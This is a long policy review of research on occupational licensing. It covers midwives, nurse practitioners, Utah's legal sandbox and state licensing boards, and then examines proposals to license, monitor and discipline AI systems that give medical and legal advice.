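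Customers may have assumed that everybody on the site had a licence. But in a separate survey of recent buyers of such services, only 61% were sure that the person they hired was licensed, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract. Fewer than 1% listed the licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone. This is a problem for Friedman's proposal to replace licences with voluntary certificates, because certificates protect only customers who look at them. Farronato and colleagues report some evidence, in the version they published in 2024, that customers treat reviews as a substitute for licences.

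"Consumer Protection in an Online World" also scored how demanding each state's licensing rules were for each occupation. Where the score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between cases), customers got 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more. For jobs likely to cost over $1,000, the price increase was about 21%, though that estimate is imprecise. Stricter rules did not lead to more five-star reviews or make customers more likely to use the site again.

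Still, a five-star review is weak evidence of safety. Farronato and colleagues give the example of a roofer who ignores basic safety measures. The customer may not find out until it is too late to write a review. Reviews of AI assistants would have the same weakness.

### Midwives, early doctors and child care

The strongest evidence that licensing can save lives comes from the early twentieth century. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson, Brown and colleagues compared the midwifery laws that American states passed between 1900 and 1940 with records of deaths in pregnancy and childbirth. The setting suits the question unusually well. Most women gave birth at home with one attendant, a doctor or a midwife, whose skill directly affected the outcome, and anybody could work as a midwife before these laws.

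Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Maternal deaths averaged about 650 per 100,000 births over the period studied, so licensing prevented roughly 50 deaths per 100,000 births. Many mothers had a doctor instead of a midwife, so the effect on midwives' own patients was presumably larger. If midwives attended 40% of births, as they did before the First World War, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%.

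Several checks failed to explain the result away. If states that licensed midwives were simply getting better at hygiene, deaths from tetanus and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. Maternal deaths were also not falling noticeably in the year before a law took effect. Doctors and midwives sometimes hid a death in childbirth by recording another cause, but deaths recorded under the likeliest substitutes, such as kidney inflammation, did not increase. Data from individual cities gave a similar estimate of about 7% after adjusting for each city's own trend, and estimates of around 20% without that adjustment.

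Many midwife licences were easy to get. Mississippi required no examination or schooling and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Even in states that required only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, maternal deaths fell by about 5%. The estimated fall was larger where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, but the difference could be due to chance. Deaths from childbed fever, an infection that killed many new mothers, fell, which fits with the emphasis on clean hands. Deaths from other causes also fell, perhaps because midwives had learned when to send for help.

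Many doctors at the time wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for childbed fever, although studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors often came to births from patients with infections, and they used forceps too readily. A ban would therefore probably have done harm, even though a modest licence did good. The same could be true of AI. Requiring an assistant to recognise danger signs and refer people to a doctor would resemble Mississippi's licence, while forbidding it to discuss symptoms would resemble abolishing midwifery.

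The laws don't seem to have made trained midwives scarcer. The number of women who reported being midwives in the census rose slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The census probably missed neighbours and relatives who attended one or two births a year, and many of them may have stopped. But the death records cover all mothers, including any who could no longer find an attendant, so the benefits outweighed any harm from reduced access.

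The evidence is weaker for infants. Infant deaths fell by less than 3% overall, and campaigns for breastfeeding and clean milk were also under way. Deaths among non-white infants, whose mothers used midwives much more often, fell by nearly 10%.

Law and Kim (2005) asked a similar question about doctors. They scored each state on seven rules, including whether doctors needed an examination, four years of medical school and an internship, and compared the scores with death rates from particular causes. States with stricter rules had fewer deaths from maternal causes and appendicitis. Law and Kim put most weight on appendicitis because it strikes more or less at random, so a state's wealth or habits are less likely to explain the difference. Anderson and colleagues point out, however, that the maternal result used data from only two years, 1920 and 1930, so something else that changed in the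 strict states could have caused it. The appendicitis result used data from three years. These results are suggestive evidence for licensing doctors, but they are much less solid than the evidence on midwives.

Hotz and Xiao (2011) found that state regulations on child care improved the average quality of care but reduced the number of centres. The losses were concentrated in low-income areas, according to Smith and colleagues. Some poorer families may therefore have lost their places.

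A new licence can also increase access to a service if the law previously discouraged the work. Kiser used records of American births from 1989 to 2021 to study what happened when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, mostly among low-risk pregnancies, college-educated mothers and those who paid for the birth themselves. Kiser found little sign that the health of mothers or babies changed. Where the law already makes it risky for an AI company to give medical or legal advice, a licence might similarly make more advice available.

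### Why the evidence says little about unlicensed medicine or law

Apart from the work on midwives, hardly any of these studies cover a profession before it was licensed. Most compare a strict licence with a less strict one, in places where the worst practitioners may already be gone. Anderson and colleagues warn that changing one rule in a modern health system full of licensed specialists may have a very different effect from licensing an open trade for the first time. So even if stricter rules for dentists don't improve patients' teeth, having some rule could still bring a large benefit. A general assistant that anyone can ask about anything is closer to an open trade than to a modern health system.

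Almost none of this research covers law, and none of the 29 entries in the Institute for Justice's table concerns lawyers. Every state licenses both lawyers and doctors, so researchers can't compare states that license them with states that don't. Even where a comparison is possible, the available measures of quality can mislead. Pagliero notes that the number of complaints depends on how hard it is to complain and whether customers think complaining will achieve anything.

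Rare disasters are even harder to study. Suppose one home repair in 10,000 causes a serious accident under looser rules, and strict licensing halves that risk. The website data include about 122,500 completed hires. If half took place under strict rules, we would expect about three accidents under strict rules and six under looser ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The paper acknowledges that it may not have enough data to detect very rare but serious mistakes.

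Maternal deaths were common enough to study because about one birth in 150 killed the mother. A simple comparison would need about 400,000 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5% fall from that rate. If the death rate were one in 10,000, it would need about 27 million in each group. An AI company might have that many medical conversations to analyse, but the conversations alone wouldn't show what happened to the patients afterwards.

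## What happened when nurses and non-lawyers were allowed to do more

Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, but many let people with less training do a defined part of the same work. These arrangements are the closest human precedent for giving AI assistants different levels of permission. They also provide some of the missing evidence on medicine and law, because states adopted them at different times and researchers can compare the results.

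### How far nurse practitioners can go without a doctor

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients, order tests and prescribe drugs. The training takes about half as long as a doctor's and doesn't have to include a residency, the years of hospital work that doctors do after medical school. The United States has about one nurse practitioner for every three doctors, and nurse practitioners earn about half as much as doctors.

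States differ on how closely a doctor must be involved in a nurse practitioner's work. Some grant nurse practitioners full practice authority, which lets them treat patients and prescribe on their own. Others require a doctor to supervise them or sign an agreement with them. Some, such as Minnesota, require a transitional period before they can work independently. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) reports that about half the states had not granted full practice authority in 2021. Wisconsin has recently loosened its rules, and an opinion piece in the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, *Wisconsin's nurses just got more freedom*, blamed the old rules on "professional turf wars".

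Strict rules on nurse practitioners seem to make simple care more expensive. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier et al., 2016) used insurance claims to compare the price of a well-child visit, a routine check-up, under different state rules, and found that stricter rules raised the price by 3% to 16%. Where nurse practitioners had more independence, their wages were higher and doctors' wages were lower, so nurse practitioners were probably replacing doctors for some work.

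Kleiner and colleagues found no sign that looser rules affected infant mortality or the premiums clinicians pay for malpractice insurance. This makes a large fall in safety unlikely, but neither measure would pick up a small one, because few infant deaths depend on who carried out a check-up and premiums reflect only the injuries that lead to claims.

Looser rules may also improve health. In *Just what the nurse practitioner ordered*, Alexander and Schnell (2019) studied states that let nurse practitioners prescribe without a doctor's oversight between 1990 and 2014. After the change, people reported better mental health, and deaths related to mental health fell. The improvement came mostly in areas with too few doctors, which suggests that people who had gone without treatment were now getting it. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health*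 found that parents also rated their children's health more highly after states granted nurse practitioners independence. This evidence is weaker, because parents who can easily get an appointment may worry less.

### A direct comparison in emergency departments

Nurse practitioners look worse when the alternative is a doctor in the same building. In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans, let nurse practitioners work without supervision throughout its system, regardless of state law. Chan and Chen used data from 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020 to compare nurse practitioners with doctors.

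Nurse practitioners' patients left after 120 minutes on average, against 175 for doctors' patients, and fewer of them later needed a hospital stay that better care might have prevented. But they were also younger and had fewer other illnesses, because departments tend to give nurse practitioners the easier cases, so these figures alone don't show that nurse practitioners gave better care.

Chan and Chen avoided this problem by using variation in staffing. Departments set their rosters months ahead, so the number of nurse practitioners on duty doesn't depend on who falls ill that day. Patients who arrive on a Tuesday when two are working are more likely to see one than patients who arrive on a Tuesday when none are. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so differences in their outcomes reflect who treated them.

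On this comparison, nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, or about 18 minutes, and their care cost 7% more, or about $66 a visit. Preventable hospital stays in the next 30 days were 20% more common, or one extra stay for every 400 patients. The study detected no difference in deaths within 30 days, which occurred in about 1.2% of all patients, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost a tenth.

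Nurse practitioners asked for specialist consultations 11% more often than doctors and ordered more scans and X-rays. They prescribed fewer opioids, which are dangerous for people who don't need them, and more antibiotics, where the greater danger is leaving an infection untreated. A careful clinician who was less sure of the diagnosis would probably do the same, but the nurse practitioners' patients still came back with infections more often than the doctors' patients did.

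The extra cost was 12% for patients with the greatest number of other illnesses and 25% for those with the most dangerous conditions. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would outperform a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. The gap in annual spending between providers at the 75th and 25th percentiles of their profession was about three times the average gap between the professions.

The Emergency Nurses Association had concerns about the study's method and thought it minimised the role of advanced nurses, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The American Medical Association was keener, and published an interview with Chan titled *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*. Each association's reaction fit its members' interests. Chan and Chen found similar results when they expanded the sample to 2.2 million visits at 110 departments,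 so the results don't depend on an unusual set of hospitals.

### Why the studies of nurse practitioners disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they compare nurse practitioners with different alternatives. A veteran in an emergency department who doesn't see a nurse practitioner sees a doctor, while a depressed person in a county with hardly any doctors may see nobody. The results could both be right, because nurse practitioners could easily be a little worse than doctors and much better than no care.

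Suppose 1.2% of patients who see a doctor later have a preventable hospital stay, compared with 1.45% of those who see a nurse practitioner and 3% of those who see nobody. The first two figures are close to those for the veterans, and the third is invented. Independent practice would then reduce preventable hospital stays if more than 14% of the nurse practitioners' patients would otherwise have gone without care. This is probably true in many rural counties, but not in an emergency department with a doctor on duty.

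The difficulty of the work also varies. Most earlier comparisons come from primary care, where cases are usually simpler, and tend to find little difference between the professions. But many of those studies were small. Chan and Chen cite a review in which only one trial had enough patients to test whether care was equivalent. A larger recent study of veterans' primary care also found little difference, but nearly all its data come from before the 2016 change, while nurse practitioners still worked under supervision.

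Independence can also change which patients nurse practitioners see. In *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, Ahn (2025) found that once nurse practitioners could practise alone, patients with several chronic conditions visited them more than they visited doctors. These patients resemble the ones for whom the gap was widest in emergency departments. If a state grants independence because studies of simple cases look reassuring, its nurse practitioners may therefore end up treating more complex cases than those studies covered.

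### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's supreme court opened the country's first regulatory sandbox for legal services in August 2020. The court waives some rules for approved companies and monitors what they do. The state later used the same method for AI that prescribes drugs. Some of the legal companies have owners who aren't lawyers, and some provide legal help through unlicensed people or software. The court sorts the companies into three levels by how much a lawyer is involved.

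*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) gives results up to January 2024, when the court had authorised 51 companies.

| Level | Who does the legal work | Main checks | Companies | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers who work for non-lawyers or share fees with them | Data every three months | 37 | 32,316 |
| Moderate | Unlicensed people or software, with a Utah lawyer checking quality | Monthly data and possible audits | 14 | 43,900 |
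| High | Unlicensed people or software, with little or no involvement by a lawyer | Assessment before launch, monthly data and a compulsory audit | 0 | 0 |

The regulator had received 14 complaints about these 76,216 services, or one for every 5,444. (An official figure of one in 4,011, also given in the evaluation, doesn't match these totals.) Nine of the complaints, or one for every 8,468 services, alleged harm such as a wrong legal result or a right lost through bad advice. The overall complaint rate had been higher in June 2022, at about one in 2,100, according to Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022).

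These rates are low, but clients often don't recognise bad advice, so complaints undercount it. If only one person in a hundred complained after harmful advice, the true rate would be about one in 85. The regulator had completed only three audits, which judged the services at least satisfactory. Nobody collects comparable figures for ordinary law firms, so we can't tell whether the sandbox companies did better or worse.

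Most of the work was also fairly conventional. Lawyers, their employees and form-filling software with a lawyer's involvement provided 79% of the services. Unlicensed people and more independent software must therefore have provided well under half of the services, even at the moderate level. The complaint rate mainly reflects the work of lawyers in companies with unusual owners.

Software companies did take part in the sandbox. Law360 described Rocket Lawyer, an online legal service with about 30 million American users, as the most prominent early participant. More recent participants include Superlegal/Lawgeex, a contract-review business. The Utah State Bar's *Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation Customer Feedback Form* tells clients that some companies may provide "technology-based services such as AI". But the published totals don't separate software from people, so they can't show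 how well any AI system performed. The court had authorised only one company at the high level, and it withdrew without launching a service, so the sandbox has produced no evidence about legal AI working without a lawyer.

The evidence on access is mixed. By autumn 2022, the companies had provided services in 27 of Utah's 29 counties, including 15 of the 17 with fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents, according to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022). But business law was the largest category every month from August 2022, and housing problems dropped out of the published rankings in September, so tenants facing eviction probably gained little.

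The court has narrowed the sandbox since 2023. It paused new applications that year and began requiring companies to show they would reach underserved people. When it told the office to resume in September 2024, it required those people to be in Utah. It also excluded for-profit immigration services, although immigration had been the second-largest category in January 2024.

Companies used to pay $250 a year plus 0.5% of their sandbox revenue, but in February 2025 the court set a flat annual fee of $5,000. A company with $100,000 in sandbox revenue now pays $5,000 instead of $750, while one with more than $950,000 pays less than before. The flat fee favours large companies, although the sandbox's stated purpose is to help people who can't afford lawyers.

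Companies also have little assurance about the future, because the pilot runs to August 2027 and offers no route to a permanent licence, according to the Utah State Bar's *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. In 2025 the regulator replaced its monthly reports with a much less detailed table. IAALS, the legal research institute behind the evaluation, had reason to hope for good results because it had developed the model that Utah largely followed, but in its summary it describes many of the innovations as "relatively low-risk and incremental".

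### Arizona and Washington

Arizona changed its ordinary rules instead of running an experiment. Since 2021 it has allowed non-lawyers to own law firms, and it calls firms with such owners alternative business structures. Complaints looked rare there too. In 2022 Above the Law, citing the state supreme court, reported that the court had received none about these firms. But the firms still rely on lawyers for legal work, so this is evidence about ownership more than about advice from people with less training.

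Arizona's legal paraprofessionals are a closer parallel to nurse practitioners. Their own licence lets them advise clients and represent them in court without a lawyer's supervision in a few fields, including family law.

Washington had tried a similar licence earlier. In 2012, its supreme court created the limited license legal technician, who could help people with divorce, child custody and other family matters. Applicants had to take legal courses, pass examinations and, under the original rules, work for 3,000 hours under a lawyer, or about a year and a half full-time. Only a few dozen people had qualified by June 2020, when the court decided to stop admitting new ones. It cited the programme's cost and the small number of people interested, not harm to clients.

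LexBlog's *Utah Took the Plunge* (2020) argued that Utah's open approach had a much better chance of improving access. Utah has delivered many more services than Washington's few dozen technicians could have, but mostly by letting lawyers work for different kinds of companies. Neither state's experience shows that large numbers of people without law degrees can give good legal advice on their own.

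### Task lists, referral and the cost of qualifying

A narrow list of tasks seems to help, provided someone sorts the cases. Chan and Chen estimate that sending a random quarter of emergency patients to nurse practitioners would cost the veterans' system $129 million a year, even after savings on wages. Sending the least complex quarter instead would cost about a fifth as much. Hospital staff can make this choice because they see the patient first. A general assistant usually gets the question directly from the user, who may not know that a headache is unusual, so the system would have to recognise which cases fall outside its tier.

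Referral is also easier for a nurse practitioner, who can examine the patient, order a scan and ask a specialist for help. A chatbot can recommend a doctor, but it can't make sure the user sees one. Utah's moderate level is closer to the nurse practitioner's situation because a lawyer has to develop the service and check its quality. But a lawyer may not read every answer, and a client in a hurry may act on a wrong one before the next check.

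Utah's reporting rules are the part of its model most useful for regulating AI. Companies must record what each client wanted, received and paid, and how the matter ended. Some companies found the requirements unclear, and one described them as the hardest part of participating. If a regulator didn't require AI companies to track outcomes in the same way, it would have to rely on complaints.

The cost of qualifying should matter less for AI than it did in Washington, because a company can spread it over far more clients than one technician could serve. But a single state may still be too small a market. Some companies that wanted to join Utah's sandbox stayed out because their business would have been legal only there, and AI companies might also skip a small state that has its own demanding test.

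Regulators have one advantage with AI, because they could test the particular system that will give the advice, and retest it after updates, instead of relying on the average quality of a group. Doctors and nurse practitioners overlap so much in performance that a professional title is a fairly poor guide to how well a particular person will do. Chan and Chen also found that pay had little to do with performance within each profession, so employers apparently struggle to identify their best clinicians.

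Licensing AI assistants would also start from a different point. Nurse practitioners gained powers the law had denied them, so each reform added a source of care. General assistants already answer medical and legal questions, and a licensing requirement would block some of those answers. If an assistant gives people in an area short of doctors some of the help a nurse practitioner would, blocking it could reverse part of the gain that Alexander and Schnell found.

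## How licensing boards behave

Licensing keeps protecting the public only if someone revokes the licences of practitioners who turn out to be dangerous. In the United States, state licensing boards do this for most professions, and several proposals for AI licences would give similar work to these boards or to new ones like them. The existing boards also decide whom to admit, write many of the detailed rules and pursue people who work without a licence.

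### Who sits on the boards

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, looked up the membership rules of all 1,790 state licensing boards. The law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of members licensed by that board. Some boards license several occupations, and the count drops to 1,239 (69%) if it includes only boards where a single occupation must hold the majority. Neither figure includes state bar associations, which discipline lawyers in some states.

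Practitioners probably control even more boards in practice. Allensworth read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that seats for outsiders often stayed empty, in one case for five years. Accountants have no legal majority on California's accountancy board, but they had a majority at every meeting with minutes online, because only the outsiders missed meetings. The public member of South Carolina's dental board is not allowed to vote on licensing examinations.

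Professional associations also influence who sits on licensing boards. In dozens of states, the governor must pick the industry's members from a list that the association draws up, according to *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022), a study from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group. If a medical board gained power over AI, people whose work AI might replace would therefore hold most of its votes. Utah's medical board has already objected to a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions.

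Boards tend to raise entry standards over time. Tennessee's board for alcohol and drug counsellors raised the supervised practice it required of new counsellors from an initial 1,500 hours to 6,000 over 30 years. The example comes from Allensworth's book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), as reviewed by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Pagliero found that bar exams get harder when more candidates apply, which is odd if the exam only checks whether each candidate is good enough to practise. A board could likewise raise the pass mark for AI systems as more of them reached it.

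### Discipline of doctors and lawyers

In 2019 a doctor named Michael LaPaglia asked Tennessee's medical board to let him practise again. He had pleaded guilty to federal charges of drug trafficking and health care fraud after selling prescriptions for cash while on probation with the same board for an earlier drug offence. The member who led the discussion was on his second day in the job and had received a two-hour orientation. He concluded that LaPaglia had "a good heart", and the board reinstated the licence with fewer restrictions than before. Nobody had told the panel about an earlier disciplinary case in North Carolina, although it was publicly available online.

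*Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) argues that such leniency is typical. A state audit in Georgia found that about 2% of complaints against doctors led to public discipline, and an older estimate for lawyers is about 5%. Many complaints are presumably groundless, so these figures alone don't prove neglect. But private discipline, such as a warning letter, was eight times as common as public action against doctors, which suggests that boards often find a complaint troubling but don't tell the public.

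The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record, allows a better test because it includes doctors whom others had already judged dangerous. Oshel and Steinbrook (2024) analysed it for Public Citizen, a consumer group, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*. Hospitals and similar bodies had restricted 933 doctors as immediate threats to health or safety, and only 54% had ever faced action by a licensing board. Of the 9,837 doctors with five or more malpractice payments since 1990, 75% had never faced board action. The malpractice figure is weaker evidence, since lawsuits are a poor measure of competence.

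Boards also differ widely in how often they discipline doctors. Nationally, they took 0.81 serious actions a year for every 1,000 doctors, but Ohio's rate was 1.82 and neighbouring Indiana's was 0.17. Differences between the two states' doctors surely don't explain all of that eleven-fold gap. The Data Bank will alert a board to new reports about its licensees for $2.50 per doctor per year, yet 32 boards had not enrolled any doctors in 2023.

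Allensworth and Gallagher also compared Tennessee's medical board with the British tribunal that disciplines doctors. The table gives the share of cases in which the doctor had to stop practising, at least for a time.

| Type of case | Tennessee, 2016–2020 | UK, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 56% | 88% |
| Sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Fraud | 63% | 89% |

The Tennessee figures include doctors who retired or gave up their licences voluntarily. The board itself revoked the licence in only 33% of sexual misconduct cases. However, Tennessee took serious action against more than twice as large a share of its doctors as Britain did. Allensworth and Gallagher think misconduct is more common in Tennessee, but perhaps the British tribunal hears only the worst cases, which would make its penalties look harsher.

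The evidence on lawyers is similar. Of those who keep their licence after a first disciplinary action, 48% offend again and 24% are eventually disbarred. Disciplined lawyers also tend to leave firms and work alone for clients such as immigrants and poor defendants. *The Fallen Professional* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession), an extract from Allensworth's book, describes how disciplined doctors similarly move to treating patients who are poor, in prison or addicted. Lenient discipline therefore does most harm to people with few alternatives, who are also the most likely to rely on a free AI assistant.

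A stricter entrance exam might not prevent much of this. Pagliero found little evidence on whether exam results predict how well people later do the job, so bar exam scores may be a poor guide to a lawyer's risk of discipline. There is also reason to expect a weak link, since an exam can test whether lawyers know filing deadlines but not whether they will steal from clients. Allensworth and Gallagher cite a study of 280 serious ethical violations by doctors, 99% of which involved intentional wrongdoing.

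Boards seem much keener to pursue unlicensed workers than licensed ones. *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025), an opinion piece in Minding the Campus, cites Allensworth's data as showing that boards are ten times more likely to act against unlicensed workers than in response to consumer complaints. One innocent reason may be that it is easier to prove that someone has no licence than that someone with a licence did bad work. Whatever the reason, a company whose assistant gave medical advice without approval could expect more attention than a careless doctor.

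### The North Carolina dental case

The most important limit on how boards treat outsiders comes from the Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Shops and salons had started whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and dentists complained to the state's dental board. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry, but the board sent at least 47 letters to tell whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The businesses stopped offering the service.

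Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to band together to keep rivals out of a market. States are exempt, and the board claimed the same immunity as a state agency. The court disagreed, by six votes to three. A board controlled by people who compete in the market is immune only if it is carrying out a clearly stated state policy and the state actively supervises it. The board didn't argue that anyone had supervised it. It had relied on its own letters to stop the whitening businesses, though it could have asked a judge to do so.

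Active supervision requires a supervisor who reviews the substance of a board's decisions as well as the procedure, and who has the power to veto or change them. The supervisor must actually carry out these reviews and can't be a competitor in the same market. The state doesn't have to manage the board from day to day.

Suppose a board of doctors tells an AI company that its assistant's answers about rashes are unlicensed medicine. The board would keep its immunity only if a state official who doesn't compete with the assistant considered whether the order served the state's policy and had the power to cancel it. Otherwise the company could sue, though it would still have to prove that the board had restrained trade unreasonably. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, sued the North Carolina State Bar within four months of the ruling. Allensworth counted more than a dozen suits against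 boards by 2017.

State legislatures, and state supreme courts when they make rules, are immune from antitrust law even without supervision. An AI company therefore couldn't use the ruling to challenge a statute or court rule that banned legal advice by software. Antitrust law also gives a board no reason to be stricter with its own members, because its purpose is to protect competition.

### Expertise, money and missed complaints

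Defenders of the boards reply that outsiders often can't tell a reasonable decision from a reckless one. This is a fair point about medicine, where the right dose for one patient could kill another, but a panel can include experts without giving them control. In the main British case that Allensworth and Gallagher describe, each three-member panel had one or two doctors and at least one lawyer, all trained and paid for the work. An AI panel would need doctors to judge whether an answer was dangerous, and also people who know how to test software, since few doctors do.

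Boards are also short of money and staff. Most depend on licence fees, which board members also pay and would rather keep low. The one study of how medical boards' membership affects discipline found that boards with more staff and funding imposed more discipline, but that having more public members had no strong effect. Allensworth and Gallagher object that doctors dominated every board in the study, so it couldn't show what would happen if outsiders had control. They are right, but the case for better funding is still stronger than the case for changing who sits on the board.

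Complaint systems would miss many errors even if boards were well funded and impartial. LaPaglia's customers got the drugs they paid for and had no reason to complain. Other patients don't know the board exists. A government agency that waited for complaints about AI would have the same problem. According to the Cato Institute, Allensworth recommends in her book that boards have enough money to look for bad practitioners themselves, a majority of outside members, and clearer rules for hearings. She would still license doctors and lawyers.

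### What discipline could mean for software

A medical board can reprimand a doctor, impose conditions, suspend the licence or revoke it. A regulator could similarly publish a warning about an AI system, require it to refer certain questions to a doctor, suspend one version or ban it from a field.

Incompetence should be easier to prove in software than in a doctor. Members of medical boards have told researchers that they struggle to decide how many negligent acts amount to incompetence. Suppose the limit is one dangerous mistake in 10,000 consultations, and a doctor with 3,000 consultations a year makes them at two and a half times that rate. The doctor would make about three in four years, which could be bad luck. An AI system with the same rate would give about 25 dangerous answers in a test of 100,000 questions, where the limit allows 10, and chance would almost never explain the difference.

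Suspending one version of an assistant is also easier in some ways than suspending a doctor, because no one loses a career and the company can quickly switch users back to the previous version if it was safe. But if a popular assistant has no safe replacement, suspending it could leave millions of people without answers on the same day, compared with perhaps 2,000 patients who must go elsewhere when a doctor is suspended. A regulator might therefore hesitate even longer than a medical board does, unless it could suspend something narrower, such as answers about one drug. A large company could also afford a long legal fight, and boards already settle many cases with individual doctors because hearings cost too much.

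A recall could help people who have already received bad advice. A company that keeps records could find everyone its assistant had told the wrong dose and send them a correction, much faster than a medical practice could. But it couldn't reach people who had used the assistant without an account or had downloaded the model.

Public error reports would depend on AI companies being honest, just as the National Practitioner Data Bank depends on hospitals being honest. Some hospitals avoid reporting a doctor by letting them resign before an investigation starts, and an AI company could fix an error without reporting it. But outsiders can ask an AI system the same question and publish its answer, while they can't test a surgeon that way. Finding out what happened to users would probably require reporting rules like those in Utah's legal sandbox.

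Liability could make patterns of harm easier to see, because claims about one assistant would go to the same few companies. Claims in medicine are spread across thousands of doctors, and licensing boards often fail to act on them. A user would still have to prove that the assistant's answer caused the injury, which is difficult if they also searched the web and asked a relative.

Revocation is harder to apply to software than to a person. A company could retrain a banned model slightly and release it under a new name, and the regulator would have to decide whether the ban still applied. Banning the company instead would keep out its later systems, even much safer ones. Boards can also be too slow for software. A journalist found that Florida's medical board took an average of 434 days to resolve a case, and an AI company might replace a model several times in that period.

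## Proposals to license or certify AI for medicine and law

Bressman and colleagues think licensing suits general AI systems better than device approval does, and they would put medical AI through much the same stages as a human doctor. A summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares current worries about AI, such as invented facts and declining performance, with worries about medicine in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors.

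An AI system would first take a national board examination on a defined set of skills. It would then spend a pilot period under supervision in an accredited health system, as a new doctor does in a residency. If it did well, it would get a licence stating which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. For example, the licence might let it read adults' chest scans alone but require a doctor to check its readings of children's scans.

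Hospitals would still choose which licensed functions to use, much as they now approve a surgeon for particular operations. Each hospital's AI committee would track the system's results and could switch it off if they fell below a threshold. Every year, the system would retake an updated version of the tests, and a board would review its clinical results. The board could put it on probation, demand a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence. A public database would list disciplined systems.

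Bressman and colleagues prefer a new federal board to run the licensing. They also describe a version that relies on existing bodies, in which the FDA assesses systems before release and state medical boards handle discipline. That would probably be easier to set up, but state medical boards are often lenient with doctors and have a financial reason to be harsh with AI.

Liability would depend on how independent the system was. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for high-risk functions and for systems with restricted licences, while the developer would be liable for lower-risk functions that the system performs more independently. This is reasonable if supervisors can catch the errors, but the developer, who knows the system best, would bear the least liability for its most dangerous work. Vaidya reported that provider groups argue a tool's makers are best equipped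 to evaluate it, so these groups would surely object.

### A rural clinic and its AI licence

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed a similar licence in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026. They were most concerned with AI that plans and carries out tasks without human supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how the licence would work in a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors.

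The AI would first take the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the three-step exam for doctors. It would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on every step and on any relevant specialist exams. Doctors face a lower standard, because most candidates who score below the median still pass. But an AI that scores well may not perform as well with real patients.

Next, the AI would see a set number of the clinic's patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. If it saw 500 patients and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 83 hours, and a clinic without doctors would have to find the reviewers elsewhere. Such a small sample could also miss dangerous mistakes. A system that makes one such mistake in 1,000 visits has about a 61% chance of getting through 500 visits without one. If it then handled 5,000 visits a year, it would make about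 five of these mistakes each year.

If the AI passed this stage, it would get a licence for a defined scope in that setting. In Bergman's example, it would be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. A farmer with a strained back could get advice the same day instead of waiting weeks or driving for hours. If the farmer had chest pain, the AI would hand the case to a human. The AI might correctly identify a bladder infection, but a clinician would still have to approve the antibiotic.

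This restriction weakens Bergman's case for the licence. He argues that systems working with little or no supervision could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, but that AI which only helps existing clinicians can't, because the supply of clinicians still limits how many patients get care. Under the licence in his example, however, every patient who needs a prescription still needs a clinician, so the clinic would gain much more if the AI later earned a wider scope.

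The licence would last for one or two years, with monitoring throughout, and the clinic would have to check the results among its own patients. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a warning that a vendor's good results may not hold up elsewhere. The accredited centres in Bressman's design could review cases more easily, but their patients might be quite unlike those in a farming county. Testing in every clinic would avoid this problem, but if a thousand clinics each reviewed 500 cases, they would need half a million reviews. A full trial in a few similar clinics and a shorter check in each new one might be a reasonable compromise.

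A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, within the federal health department, would certify the systems and fund this through fees on developers. Its certificates would bind the states, so a company would face one test of competence instead of fifty. But states would still decide on scope of practice and supervision, so a state hostile to clinical AI could presumably allow a certified system to do very little. The plan also needs an act of Congress, because an executive order can't override state law by itself.

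In 2026 the White House suggested voluntary reviews of some of the most powerful models before release. Bergman thinks this is the wrong level of review for medicine, because the risk to patients depends on how and where a clinic deploys a system.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 cites the JAMA proposal as one of its influences, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get AI devices through FDA review. The FDA's paper contains 26 questions and sets no policy. The FDA says the paper also does not describe the evidence the agency currently expects from companies.

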